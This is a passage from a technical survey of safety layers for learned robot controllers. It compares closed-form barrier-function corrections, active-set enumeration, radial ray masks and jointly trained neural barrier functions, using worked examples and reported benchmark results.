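Correcting for the two walls one after the other gives a safe action, though not the closest one. With other constraints, the result may be unsafe. Suppose a vehicle behind the robot requires u₁ ≥ 1.8, while wall 1 still requires u₁ + u₂ ≤ 2. Correcting (2, 1) for wall 1 gives (1.5, 0.5), and then correcting for the vehicle gives (1.8, 0.5), which exceeds wall 1's limit again. In the opposite order, the result is (1.5, 0.5), which is too slow for the vehicle. Repeating the cycle halves the excess each time, but that amounts to an iterative solver.

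Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, correct for all the violated constraints in one step:

u = û − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹ ReLU(Aû − b)

The ReLU acts on each component separately, and the matrix in front of it puts every violated constraint exactly on its boundary while leaving the values of the others unchanged. For the two walls this gives (1.2, 0.8), the exact projection. For the wall and the vehicle it gives (2, 0), which is safe but lies 1 away from the proposal. The closest safe action, (1.8, 0.2), is only 0.82 away because it uses the slack in the vehicle's constraint, which HardNet leaves unchanged. HardNet's Jacobian can also lengthen a gradient, which the projection's Jacobian never does. In the wall and vehicle case, an incoming gradient of (1, −1) becomes (2, 0).

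HardNet requires that some action satisfy all the constraints and that the rows of A be linearly independent, so A can have no more rows than the action has components. An upper and a lower limit on the same quantity share a row. Even so, if a robot moving in a plane has speed limits on both velocity components, those limits use both available rows and leave none for a wall constraint.

Min and Azizan tested the layer on a wheeled robot avoiding two elliptical obstacles. The robot never violated a constraint, and its average cost was 519, compared with 948 for a QP that corrected a fixed controller. Evaluation took 2.7 milliseconds, compared with 579 for the QP. The QP version had no trained network, so the lower cost comes more from training than from the formula.

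*FISAR* (Sun, Kim and How, 2020) had already reached an equivalent formula by changing how the projection measures distance. In a projection that minimises ½(u − û)ᵀQ(u − û), the multipliers affect one another through the matrix AQ⁻¹Aᵀ. Sun and colleagues choose Q to make this matrix the identity, so each multiplier is the ReLU of its own constraint's violation, and the correction Q⁻¹Aᵀλ simplifies to HardNet's. HardNet therefore returns the closest safe action, but under a measure of distance that depends on the constraints. FISAR applies the formula to updates to the policy's parameters rather than to actions. A network usually has far more parameters than there are constraints, which makes the condition on the rows easier to meet.

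### Trying every active set

A layer can find the exact projection without an iterative solver by trying every set of constraints that might be active. For each set, it projects the proposal onto the corresponding boundaries, discards the result if it breaks another constraint, and keeps the closest of the remaining candidates. In the two-wall example, wall 1 alone gives (1.5, 0.5) and wall 2 alone gives (1.2, 1). Each breaks the other wall's constraint, so the layer returns the corner (1.2, 0.8).

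With n action components, the layer never needs to handle more than n constraints at a time. Two components and 30 constraints give 465 sets of one or two constraints, which is manageable. The quadrotor layer, with four components and 110 constraints, would have about 6 million sets of up to four.

*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds a layer on this enumeration and adds a learned term that can slide the action along a boundary. The layer accepts any number of constraints, including dependent ones. In one test, each problem had five outputs, five inequalities and three equalities. Counting each equality as two inequalities gives 1,023 sets. CAffNet took 1.3 seconds for 1,000 problems and satisfied every constraint. HardNet took 1.8 milliseconds but violated nearly all the equalities, because the problem had too many constraints for its formula. A lighter version of CAffNet, which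 tries only single constraints and the largest sets, took 0.7 seconds. It tries the same sets as the full version when the action has two components, but may miss the closest action when there are more.

### Merging the barriers first

Wang and colleagues reduce the number of constraints before the projection. They merge all the barrier functions into one, using a construction from Molnar and Ames (2023), in *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications*:

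h = −(1/σ) ln(e^(−σh₁) + … + e^(−σh_N))

The parameter σ, which both papers write as κ, sets how closely h follows the smallest of the N barrier values. The sum is at least as large as its largest term and at most N times as large, so

min hᵢ − (ln N)/σ ≤ h ≤ min hᵢ

If h is non-negative, every hᵢ is too. The merged safe set therefore lies inside the original one, and the difference shrinks as σ grows.

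The gradient of h is a weighted average of the original gradients, with weights wᵢ = e^(−σ(hᵢ − h)) that add up to one. The barrier closest to zero has the largest weight. The CBF condition for h is a single linear constraint on the action, so the ReLU formula applies. Automatic differentiation handles both the merging and the correction.

Molnar and Ames also merge requirements when only one of them has to hold. For example, a robot is clear of a rectangular obstacle if it is beyond any one of the four sides. An ordinary QP can't express this choice because it enforces all its constraints at once.

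In the two-wall example, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1.2. With σ = 2, the merged barrier is 1.108 and the weights are 0.168 and 0.832. With α(h) = h, the constraint is

u₁ + 0.168u₂ ≤ 1.108

The proposal (2, 1) exceeds this by 1.06, and the formula returns (0.969, 0.827), which is 1.05 away from the proposal. The QP's solution, (1.2, 0.8), is only 0.82 away, but at that corner the network gets no gradient through û. The formula keeps one gradient direction, so an incoming gradient of (0, 1) becomes (−0.16, 0.97). The layer removes only one direction however many barriers it merges, so action aliasing no longer affects a whole wedge of proposals at the corner.

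The result depends strongly on σ:

| Layer | Merged h | Safe action | Distance from proposal | u₁ + u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 0.829 | (0.649, 0.581) | 1.41 | 1.23 |
| σ = 2 | 1.108 | (0.969, 0.827) | 1.05 | 1.80 |
| σ = 5 | 1.196 | (1.179, 0.985) | 0.82 | 2.16 |
| σ = 20 | 1.200 | (1.200, 1.000) | 0.80 | 2.20 |
| QP | – | (1.200, 0.800) | 0.82 | 2.00 |

With σ = 5 or more, the merged layer's action moves the robot toward wall 1 faster than that wall's own CBF condition permits. This is still safe in continuous time, because wall 1 gains weight as the robot gets closer to it, but it can be dangerous with discrete time steps. Even with σ = 2, the merged constraint allows the action (0, 6), which would take the robot through wall 1 if held for half a second. With the QP and κ = 1, the robot could hold any permitted action for a full second without crossing a wall.

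### Time per training step

Wang and colleagues trained a stochastic policy with SAC to steer an agent past three obstacles to a goal, using σ = 2 and α(h) = 5h. All the barrier functions stayed positive throughout 1,000 training episodes, and all 200 test runs were safe. They then measured the average solving time per training step, in seconds, with more obstacles and with two differentiable QP layers, including the batched layer by Amos and Kolter.

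| Constraints | Formula | Batched QP | CVXPYLayers | Batched QP ÷ formula | CVXPYLayers ÷ formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 7.2 | 47 |
| 10 | 0.024 | 0.25 | 1.45 | 10.4 | 60 |
| 30 | 0.043 | 0.40 | 2.26 | 9.3 | 53 |

By these figures, the formula is at least 7 times faster than the batched QP, although the paper's conclusion gives 7 times as the maximum. With three constraints, a million steps would take 5 hours with the formula, 36 hours with the batched QP and almost 10 days with CVXPYLayers.

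Going from 3 constraints to 30 multiplied the three methods' times by 2.4, 3.1 and 2.7, whereas cubic growth would have multiplied them by 1,000. Overheads probably explain this, as they did for other small layers. Even the formula took 18 milliseconds, far longer than its arithmetic requires, so better software might speed up all three methods and change the ratios.

The comparison covers speed only. Wang and colleagues don't report whether the policy trained with the merged barrier earned as much reward as one trained with a QP layer.

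### Narrow gaps

Merging is most conservative where several barriers have nearly the same value. Coker and Cui (2026), in *Exact-Safe MPPI*, prove that when k barriers tie for the smallest value, the merged barrier is at least (ln k)/σ below that value. Where one barrier is clearly the smallest, this gap shrinks exponentially as σ grows.

A robot in the middle of a corridor is equally far from both sides. If h₁ and h₂ are those distances in metres and σ is 2, the merged barrier is 0.35 metres less than either distance. A corridor less than 0.69 metres wide is entirely outside the merged safe set, even if the robot would fit through it. With σ = 20, that width falls to 0.07 metres.

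Coker and Cui show the same problem with a planner that samples many possible action sequences and favours the best. In their example, the exact minimum of the barriers reaches 0.396 in a gap between two obstacles, but merging subtracts 0.462, which makes the value negative and closes the gap. Drawing more samples can't reopen it, because the filter corrects every sample. Coker and Cui return to a QP with a separate constraint for each barrier whose value is within a set tolerance of the smallest.

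Raising σ makes gaps passable, but the weights then change more abruptly as the robot moves. Molnar and Ames show that in the limit of infinite σ the action jumps at corners, which real motors may not be able to follow. The right σ also depends on the units of the barriers. Wang and colleagues use squared distances, so their σ = 2 isn't equivalent to σ = 2 in the corridor.

### Limits on the action

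The formula doesn't enforce upper or lower limits on the action. A network can keep its proposal within the motors' range, but the correction may move it outside, and clipping the result can then violate the constraint. Suppose wall 1 moves towards the robot, so that the constraint becomes u₁ + u₂ ≤ −1, and each component must stay between −0.6 and 0.6. For the proposal (0.5, −0.5), the formula returns (0, −1). Clipping changes this to (0, −0.6), which violates the constraint, although (−0.5, −0.5) would satisfy both the constraint and the limits.

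When no permitted action is safe, a QP solver can report that the problem is infeasible, but the formula still returns an action. In the earlier braking example, it would return more braking than the brakes can deliver. A layer that uses the formula should therefore check the result against the motors' limits and have a fallback.

Wang and colleagues leave explicit action limits to future work. *A Closed-Form Control for Safety Under Input Constraints* (2024) handles them by treating the action as part of the state. The controller commands an input that changes the action over time, so a limit on the action becomes a limit on the state, with its own barrier function. The method then merges these barriers with the others and applies an explicit formula. Each limit adds at least one barrier, which can make the merged barrier more conservative.

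### Where the merged gradient vanishes

The formula divides by ‖a‖², so it fails where the action has no effect on the merged barrier. This can happen even if each original barrier has a large gradient. In the middle of the corridor, for example, the two gradients are opposite and equally weighted, so they cancel. Molnar and Ames explain that h is a valid CBF only if L_f h + α(h) ≥ 0 at every such point, because no choice of action can help there. Wang and colleagues' theorem assumes this condition, and their formula leaves the proposed action unchanged wherever the action's effect is exactly zero.

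Points close to the middle can be worse. In a corridor 0.6 metres wide, with σ = 2 and α(h) = h, a robot 1 centimetre off centre is 0.29 metres from the nearer wall, but the merged barrier is −0.047 and its gradient is only 0.02. The constraint therefore requires the robot to move towards the centre at 2.3 metres per second or more. At that speed it overshoots the centre within 5 milliseconds, and the formula then reverses its direction.

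With velocity commands and fixed walls, a robot that starts where the merged barrier is positive never enters such a corridor if its time steps are short enough. It can still end up in one if it starts there or a disturbance pushes it in. For systems that keep moving without a command, the designer has to check the condition throughout the safe set. Adding a small constant to ‖a‖² limits the size of the correction, but the corrected action may then violate the constraint.

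### The same formula in latent space

*Latent Barrier Steering* (Zhang, Li and da Silva, 2026) applies the merged barrier and the ReLU formula to a planner's latent vector instead of the robot's action. The planner is a generative model that turns this vector, a short list of numbers, into a path of H + 1 waypoints. Nearby latent vectors give similar paths, while distant ones may give different routes, such as passing above an obstacle instead of below it.

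Each waypoint has a safety margin, and log-sum-exp merges these margins into one function of the latent vector. The merged margin is at most ln(H + 1)/σ below the worst waypoint's margin. The formula then adjusts the latent vector's rate of change by the smallest amount that raises the merged margin fast enough. This can move the whole path to a safer route, whereas correcting waypoints one by one may leave the path safe but short of the goal.

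The formula needs a nonzero gradient here too. That gradient has to pass through the generative model, so each step takes much more computation than in a safety layer for actions. Zhang and colleagues still use a QP afterwards to correct any waypoints that remain unsafe. They prove that a better merged margin tightens the bound on how long this correction takes, up to the merging error and any difference between the planned path and the one the QP receives.

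## Scaling actions towards a safe interior point

A radial map starts from an interior point, an action that satisfies every constraint with some margin. The layer follows the ray from this point through the proposed action, computes the distance to the safe boundary along it, and rescales the proposal's offset from the interior point to stay within that distance. The result is safe because the safe action set is convex. The layer doesn't need to solve a quadratic program, but the action it returns is generally not the safe action closest to the proposal.

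### The gauge map and the ray mask

Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, used a radial map called the gauge map to regulate the frequency of a simulated power grid. Let c be the interior point and v the network's output, with each component between −1 and 1. The gauge of v is the factor by which the safe set, centred on c, would have to grow or shrink for v to lie on its boundary. For the constraints Au ≤ b, it is a maximum over the rows:

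γ(v) = maxᵢ aᵢv/(bᵢ − aᵢc)

The executed action is

u = c + (‖v‖∞/γ(v)) v

where ‖v‖∞ is the largest absolute value among the components of v. An output on the edge of the network's range therefore lands on the edge of the safe set, and an output halfway to the edge lands halfway.

Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, apply the same idea to an ordinary proposed action û. Their ray mask is

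u = c + (λ_safe/λ_all)(û − c)

where λ_safe is the distance from c to the edge of the safe set in the direction of û, and λ_all is the distance to the edge of the full action range. If c is the centre of that range, the ray mask and the gauge map give the same result.

In the two-wall example, suppose the interior point is (0, 0) and each action component is limited to ±2. The ray from (0, 0) through the proposed action, (2, 1), leaves the safe set at (1.2, 0.6), where it meets wall 2's limit, and leaves the action range at (2, 1). The first exit is 0.6 times as far from the interior point as the second, so the mask scales the proposal by 0.6 and returns (1.2, 0.6). This is 0.89 away from the proposal, while the QP's solution, (1.2, 0.8), is 0.82 away.

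The mask also moves proposals that are already safe. It turns (1, 0) into (0.6, 0), so the network has to propose (1.67, 0) for the robot to execute (1, 0). The network can learn to do this because exactly one proposal leads to each safe action, so there is no action aliasing. The map is one-to-one because rays from c meet only at c, and moving a proposal outwards along its ray always moves the executed action outwards too.

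### Gradients through a ray mask

Near (2, 1) the ratio is constant, so the Jacobian is 0.6 times the identity, whereas the projection's Jacobian there is zero. In other places the ratio depends on the direction. The mask turns (1, 2) into (0.67, 1.33), on wall 1, with the Jacobian

[[0.44, 0.11], [−0.44, 0.89]]

An incoming gradient of (1, 1), perpendicular to the wall, becomes (0, 1). The projection would return zero.

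In the section on lost gradient directions, the proposal was stuck at (1.5, 1.5), while the best action was (0.5, 0.5). The mask turns (1.5, 1.5) into (0.75, 0.75). The critic's gradient can then move the proposal inwards to (1, 1), for which the robot executes the best action, (0.5, 0.5).

*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that a ray mask's Jacobian has full rank wherever the mask is differentiable, except in a tiny region around the centre c. Full rank means that no gradient direction is lost. The proof uses spherical coordinates centred on c, in which the mask changes only the radius. The Jacobian is then triangular with positive diagonal entries, and converting back to ordinary coordinates can't reduce its rank. The projection's Jacobian, by contrast, never has full rank for an unsafe proposal.

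In ordinary coordinates, a linear mask whose Jacobian is 0.6 times the identity shrinks gradients in every direction, much like a lower learning rate. The paper also says the mask weakens gradients only along the ray, which is true only in spherical coordinates.

Stolz and colleagues prove that, for stochastic policies trained with PPO, the policy gradient has the same form as with the projection, so it makes no difference whether the mask is treated as part of the policy or the environment.

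A full-rank Jacobian helps less when the best action is on the boundary. The network then has to output an action at the edge of its range, and a tanh output approaches that edge slowly because its gradient shrinks there.

### RAYEN

Tordesillas, Klemm and colleagues (2023), in *RAYEN*, use a radial map that leaves safe proposals unchanged. For a network output v, measured from c, the executed action is

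u = c + min(‖v‖, λ_safe) v/‖v‖

RAYEN sends (2, 1) to (1.2, 0.6), like the ray mask, but leaves (1, 0) unchanged. However, it sends every unsafe proposal on a ray to the same boundary point, so aliasing returns. At (2, 1) the Jacobian is [[0, 0], [−0.3, 0.6]], and an incoming gradient of (1, 0), perpendicular to wall 2, becomes zero. RAYEN usually loses only one direction, even where the projection would land on a corner and lose two. But the proposal (1.5, 1.5) would be stuck again, since RAYEN sends it to (1, 1), where the critic's gradient is perpendicular to wall 1. Tordesillas and colleagues acknowledge that the radial gradient is missing and suggest adding an overshoot penalty to the loss.

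They also give explicit formulas for the distance to the boundary of curved constraints. For a quadratic constraint, such as a limit on total speed, the distance is the root of a quadratic equation. A linear matrix inequality requires a matrix that depends linearly on the action to have no negative eigenvalues, and the distance is computed from the largest eigenvalue of a related matrix.

In one test, networks learned to plan trajectories with 16 variables and 168 linear inequalities. RAYEN took 0.69 microseconds per problem in a batch of 512, and its average objective value was 0.75% above the optimum. A network with a projection layer, built with CVXPYLayers, took 5,054 microseconds, and its objective value was almost 12 times the optimum. Training with a penalty and projecting only afterwards brought the objective value to within 1.8% of the optimum but was no faster. Much of the difference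 in speed comes from the software, since Gurobi solved the full trajectory problem in 1,515 microseconds, less time than CVXPYLayers took to compute a projection.

These constraints were the same for every input, so RAYEN could find an interior point and remove redundant constraints in advance, which took 0.57 seconds. The same preparation took 13.4 seconds for a larger problem with 1,072 linear and 72 quadratic inequalities. A safety layer whose constraints change with the state can't do this in advance. In a smaller test, Tordesillas and colleagues changed the constraints at every step but always kept zero as an interior point. Updating the constraints took 0.2 microseconds per problem, and the average objective value was 6.1% above the optimum.

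RAYEN has also run on a real four-legged robot, an ANYmal D, where it kept motor torques within limits for individual joints, each leg and the whole robot. These limits are fixed, and zero torque satisfies them all.

### Where the interior point comes from

For velocity commands, (0, 0) is an interior point as long as the robot is on the safe side of both walls, but zero acceleration can be unsafe, as in the earlier braking example.

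A backup controller can supply the interior point instead. Tabas and Zhang compute in advance a linear controller and a set of states that the controller keeps the system inside despite any disturbance of limited size. They prove that for any state strictly inside this set, the controller's action is an interior point of the safe action set. Finding the interior point at run time takes one matrix multiplication.

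Without such a controller, the layer can solve a linear program for the Chebyshev centre, the centre of the largest ball inside the safe set:

maximise R subject to aᵢc + R‖aᵢ‖ ≤ bᵢ for every i

The largest circle's centre may not be unique. In the two-wall example with limits of ±2, the largest circle has a radius of 1.6, and its centre can be anywhere between (−0.4, −0.4) and (−0.4, 0.14). Depending on which centre the solver returns, the ray mask maps (2, 1) to a point between (1.2, 0.53) and (1.2, 0.71).

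Stolz and colleagues, like Walter and colleagues in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients*, represent sets of actions as zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points c + Gβ, where every component of β is between −1 and 1. Its centre is known, and its image under a linear model of the system is easy to compute. But the definition doesn't list the inequalities that bound the set, so finding the distance to its edge along a ray requires a linear program. If the safe action set is defined indirectly, by requiring the next state to be safe, the layer must first solve a larger convex program in every state to fit a zonotope inside the set.

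In experiments by Stolz and colleagues, fitting this set took most of the added time. On a task in which a point had to move around an obstacle to a goal, training took 0.87 hours with the ray mask and 0.05 hours with plain PPO. A simpler method, which replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones, used the same set and took 0.82 hours. The ray mask had a better return than random replacement on this task (−20 compared with −60), but the two had similar returns on two quadrotor tasks.

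An interior point that is quick to compute can also make the map hard to learn. Suppose the robot is 1 centimetre from wall 2 and far from wall 1, so that u₁ ≤ 0.01, and the layer uses (0, 0) as its interior point. The proposal (0.01, 2) moves the robot along the wall at full speed. The proposal (0.1, 2) points slightly more towards the wall, and the ray mask reduces it to (0.01, 0.2), a tenth of the speed, whereas the projection would return (0.01, 2). With a Chebyshev centre, (−0.995, 0), as the interior point, the mask returns (0.01, 1.84).

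Scaling actions towards an interior point can produce very large gradients. With (0, 0) as the interior point, the derivative of u₂ with respect to û₁ reaches about −200 when û₁ is just above 0.01. A full-rank Jacobian can therefore still cause problems when training differentiates through many time steps.

### A gauge layer compared with a QP layer

*Differentiable Safe Controller Design through Control Barrier Functions* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared a gauge layer with a differentiable QP layer on two simulated tasks. In the first, a car with a target speed of 30 metres per second followed another travelling at 16 metres per second and had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind it. In the second, two aircraft had to pass each other at a safe distance. The policy set the speed and turning rate of each aircraft, so the action had four components.

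Both networks trained by differentiating through a known model over 1 or 2 seconds. The tests lasted 20 seconds from each of five random starting states. The QP layer used CVXPYLayers, and the gauge layer solved a linear program for the Chebyshev centre. Lower costs are better, and times are in seconds:

| Controller | Car: cost | Training per epoch | Solve time | Aircraft: cost | Training per epoch | Solve time |
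|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QP added after training | 818 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 2,558 | 0.24 | 1.28 |
| QP layer in training | 258 | 11.0 | 0.35 | 1,901 | 133 | 1.30 |
| Gauge layer in training | 271 | 8.3 | 0.28 | 2,158 | 101.5 | 0.74 |
| Interior point alone | 735 | – | 0.26 | 3,496 | – | 0.69 |

Both layers did much better than a QP added after training. The gauge layer's cost was 5% higher than the QP layer's for the car and 14% higher for the aircraft, but with only five starting states and no measure of spread, these differences may be noise. Training took about a quarter less time with the gauge layer. The saving was modest because finding the interior point took more than 90% of the gauge layer's solve time (last row of the table). An explicit interior point would eliminate nearly all of that time.

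### Projection and ray masks on three tasks

Walter and colleagues made a broader comparison using SHAC, an actor-critic algorithm that differentiates through a short stretch of simulation and relies on a critic for the rest. The layer's Jacobian therefore enters every update. The tasks were balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor in a vertical plane, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They tuned the training settings without a safety layer, then used the same settings for every method.

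Each method had ten random seeds. Runs that failed to converge in the allowed number of steps count as stuck, and the average returns leave them out:

| Safety layer | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −8 (1 stuck) | −157 | −114,164 (1 stuck) |
| Projection | −8 (2 stuck) | −333 | −89,167 |
| Linear ray mask | −8 | −251 | −8,793 |

The pendulum's action has a single component, so the projection's Jacobian is zero for every unsafe action the policy proposes. Walter and colleagues attribute the extra stuck run to this. On the quadrotor, both layers lowered the return and slowed convergence, from about 20,000 steps without a layer to 46,000 with the projection and 67,000 with the ray mask.

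The ray mask's large advantage on the building task should be interpreted cautiously. Walter and colleagues suggest that noise in this task made SHAC's gradients unreliable and that the mask helped by shrinking them. Results with other algorithms conflicted. With PPO, the projection had a return of −2,293, excluding three stuck runs, compared with −339,006 for the ray mask. With SAC, the ray mask did better, returning −1,843 compared with −150,179 for the projection.

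They then tested three changes to the layers. One was **regularisation**, the added policy loss that Chen and colleagues used. It made training with the projection perform about as well as training without a safety layer, and reduced the number of stuck pendulum runs from two to one. Regularisation did little for the linear ray mask.

**A passthrough gradient** keeps the ray mask in the forward pass but replaces its Jacobian with the identity. If the best action is safe, the gradient still points in the right direction, and on the quadrotor this closed the gap to training without a layer. If the best action is unsafe, the policy can settle at the wrong point on the boundary. For example, with an interior point of (0, 0) and an unconstrained best action of (1, 2), it would settle at (0.67, 1.33) instead of the best safe action, (0.5, 1.5). Across the three tasks, five of the 30 runs got stuck.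 When Tordesillas and colleagues tried the same gradient with RAYEN on the larger trajectory problem, the cost rose from 1.4% to 147% above the optimum.

**A hyperbolic ray mask** changes safe proposals less. It places the action at a distance from c of

λ_safe · tanh(λ/λ_safe)/tanh(λ_all/λ_safe)

where λ is the proposal's own distance from c. In the two-wall example, the maps compare as follows:

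| Proposal | Projection | RAYEN | Linear mask | Hyperbolic mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0) | (0.88, 0) |
| (1.5, 0) | (1.2, 0) | (1.2, 0) | (0.9, 0) | (1.09, 0) |
| (2, 1) | (1.2, 0.8) | (1.2, 0.6) | (1.2, 0.6) | (1.2, 0.6) |

The hyperbolic mask has a weaker gradient than the linear mask for unsafe proposals. At (2, 1), moving the proposal outwards by 0.1 moves the action by 0.014 with the hyperbolic mask and 0.06 with the linear one. On its own, the hyperbolic mask produced worse policies than the projection on the two balancing tasks. With regularisation, it had the best result of any safety layer on the quadrotor, and no run got stuck on any task.

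Walter and colleagues also tried a simpler way to find the centre. It projects the proposal onto the safe set, continues in the same direction to the far side, and uses the midpoint. This method corrects only unsafe proposals, and it lowered the return from −251 to −432 on the quadrotor and from −8,793 to −79,594 on the building task. They conclude that a smooth map matters more for learning than leaving safe actions unchanged. The midpoint method also has to solve the projection's QP first, so it needs at least as much computation as the projection.

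They measured training time over 10,000 steps on the pendulum, relative to training without a safety layer:

| Safety layer | SHAC | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 5.1 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Ray mask | 9.9 | 8.1 | 7.5 |

The ray mask took longer because the safe set came from a condition on the next state. The projection required one QP per action, while the ray mask required a conic program for the centre and then a linear program for the distance to the boundary. CVXPYLayers handled all three programs. When the action has a single component, the safe set is an interval, and dedicated code could find its endpoints and midpoint with very little arithmetic.

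### When a radial map is cheaper

A radial map takes less computation than a projection when the constraints are listed explicitly and an interior point is already known. For the quadrotor layer of Yun and colleagues, with four action components and 312 inequalities, computing the gauge takes about 2,500 multiplications, which is less work than one iteration of an interior-point solver. That layer already simulates a backup controller, whose action could serve as the interior point in states where that action satisfies every inequality with a margin.

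If the layer has to search for an interior point in each state, it loses most of its speed advantage. Solving a linear program for the Chebyshev centre takes about as much computation as a small projection, and fitting a zonotope can take more. For a small layer, a fast batched QP solver may then be the better choice, since it also returns the closest safe action. The radial map's remaining advantage is its gradient, but in Walter and colleagues' experiments a regularised projection recovered much of that benefit without needing an interior point.

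## Learned barrier functions without a solver in training

Every layer so far relies on constraints that a designer has written down. These are easy to write for a robot near flat walls, but nobody may know a suitable formula for a machine with weak brakes or complicated dynamics. A neural barrier function is a neural network that maps the state x to h(x). It can provide the constraint for a QP. It can also provide a training loss, in which case the policy may not need a safety layer.

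Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, trace the idea to a 1994 proposal for learning Lyapunov functions. Practical versions appeared around 2018, and in 2019 Chang, Roohi and Gao first trained a controller and its Lyapunov function together. Others soon did the same with barrier functions. A related approach trains a network to copy the QP's answers:

| Approach | Computed in training | Computed in operation | When the system is safe |
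|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the barrier, keep the QP | The barrier network, sometimes with a QP for each sample | The barrier, its gradient and one small QP | If the barrier is valid in every state |
| Train the policy and barrier together | Losses for both networks | The policy network | If the barrier is valid and the policy obeys it in every state |
| Imitate the QP | One QP for each example | The policy network | If the imitation error stays within a known margin |

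All three conditions also assume an accurate model and short enough time steps, as with a hand-written barrier.

### Learning the barrier and keeping the QP

The QP needs a barrier that respects the limits on the action. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (2023) derives one from an existing controller. The method runs the controller from many states, records the worst safety margin on each path, and trains a network to predict that margin. Training does not require solving a QP.

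In the earlier braking example, the robot approaches wall 2 at 1 metre per second and can brake at 0.5 metres per second squared, which stops it 0.2 metres from the wall. That is the worst margin if the existing controller always brakes as hard as it can. For any approach speed v₁ the margin is h = 1.7 − p₁ − v₁². With α(h) = h, the CBF condition is

a₁ ≤ (h − v₁)/(2v₁)

which gives a₁ ≤ −0.4 here. The brakes can meet this limit whenever h is non-negative, whereas the hand-written barrier with κ₁ = κ₂ = 1 demanded braking at 0.8. The paper proves that a QP with the exact margin function protects at least as many states as the original controller did, whatever policy proposes the actions. A trained network only approximates that function.

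Didier, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Predictive Control Barrier Functions using Neural Networks*, show how such an error weakens the guarantee. They start with a filter that solves two optimisation problems at every step, and use a network to replace the first, which looks several steps ahead. The computation then no longer grows with the length of the prediction, but they can prove only that the system converges to a neighbourhood of the original safe region, and this neighbourhood depends on the network's error. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) also uses a learned barrier in a QP, and describes its approximation of the largest safe set as "measured rather than certified". That QP includes a slack variable, which weakens the guarantee further.

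Some methods in this group do solve QPs in training. Dawson and colleagues, for example, trained a barrier to keep a satellite within a range of distances from another satellite. They solved a QP with slack at each sampled state and added the slack to the loss, so one pass over their 100,000 states required solving 100,000 QPs. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, avoid solving QPs when each action component has its own upper and lower limit. In that case, the action that raises h fastest sets each component to its upper or lower limit, depending on the sign of the matching entry of L_g h.

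### The barrier conditions as losses

According to Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, a barrier must meet three conditions. The region where h is non-negative has to contain every starting state, it must contain no unsafe state, and no trajectory may leave it. Training turns each condition into a hinge loss, which is zero when the condition holds and grows in proportion to the violation:

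- For states labelled safe, max(γ − h(x), 0).
- For states labelled unsafe, max(γ + h(x), 0).
- For the rate of change, max(γ − ḣ − α(h(x)), 0).

The small positive number γ adds a margin. The training code averages or adds up each loss over the sampled states.

For the robot near wall 1, h₁ is 2. The action (2, 1) gives ḣ₁ = −3, so with γ = 0 and α(h) = h the third loss is 3 − 2 = 1. As a function of the action, this loss is max(u₁ + u₂ − 2, 0). Its gradient at (2, 1) is (1, 1), which is the direction that the projection deletes. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves the action to (1.5, 0.5) in five steps, and each step needs only a few additions.

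However, the loss doesn't guarantee that the policy obeys the constraint. Suppose the task loss is ½‖u − (2, 2)‖² and the hinge loss has weight w. With w = 0.5, the total loss is smallest at u = (1.5, 1.5), which exceeds wall 1's limit by 1. With w = 1 or more, it is smallest at the safe action (1, 1). As with dXPP's penalty, the threshold for w is the constraint's multiplier, but no QP solver computes it here, so the designer doesn't know its largest value in advance.

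If the barrier h is also a network, training can reduce the third loss by changing h instead of the action. A barrier that equals 1 everywhere never decreases, so it satisfies the third condition whatever the robot does. The loss on unsafe states rules this out, and the loss on safe states prevents the network from classifying every state as unsafe.

### Training the policy and barrier together

Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, applied these losses to groups of robots that must avoid obstacles and one another. All the robots share one barrier network and one policy network. Both are graph neural networks, which can process a varying number of neighbours. One round of training works as follows:

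1. Run the current policy and record the states.
2. Label a state unsafe if it contains a collision, and safe if the policy then avoids collisions for a fixed number of steps (32 in most tasks). Leave the remaining states unlabelled.
3. Solve a QP for target actions. These are as close as possible to the commands of a simple controller that heads for the goal, subject to the barrier from the previous round.
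4. Estimate ḣ from the change in h over one time step.
5. Add the three hinge losses to the distance between the policy's actions and the target actions, and update both networks.

The look-ahead in step 2 matters because a collision can become unavoidable before it happens. A robot 1.2 metres from wall 2 with the weak brakes above cannot stop in time if it is approaching faster than about 1.1 metres per second. If that state were labelled safe, no valid barrier function could fit the labels. When Zhang and colleagues looked only 4 steps ahead, the safety rate dropped.

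GCBF+ therefore still uses a solver in training, but not in operation. The earlier version, *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023), used no QP targets. It instead used a loss that kept the policy close to the goal-seeking controller. Near wall 1, that loss would pull the action towards (2, 1) while the hinge loss pulled it towards (1.5, 0.5), so the total loss could not reach zero. With the QP's solution as the target, both losses are zero at (1.5, 0.5).

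Training with 8 robots and 8 obstacles took about 3 hours on one GPU. Zhang and colleagues then tested the policy with up to 1,024 robots, using three training runs and 32 random starting arrangements for each. They counted a robot as successful if it reached its goal without a collision. With 128 obstacles and either 256 or 1,024 robots, over 98% of robots succeeded in both the two-dimensional and the three-dimensional task.

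The GCBF+ paper also compares its method with QP filters that use hand-written barriers. A single QP for the whole group took too much computation beyond 32 robots. When each robot solved its own QP with a cautious barrier parameter (0.1), they were about as safe as with GCBF+, but many never reached their goals. With a parameter of 1, the robots hit their action limits and collided more often. In the more complex tasks, with up to 256 robots, GCBF+ had a success rate up to 20% higher than the best of these filters.

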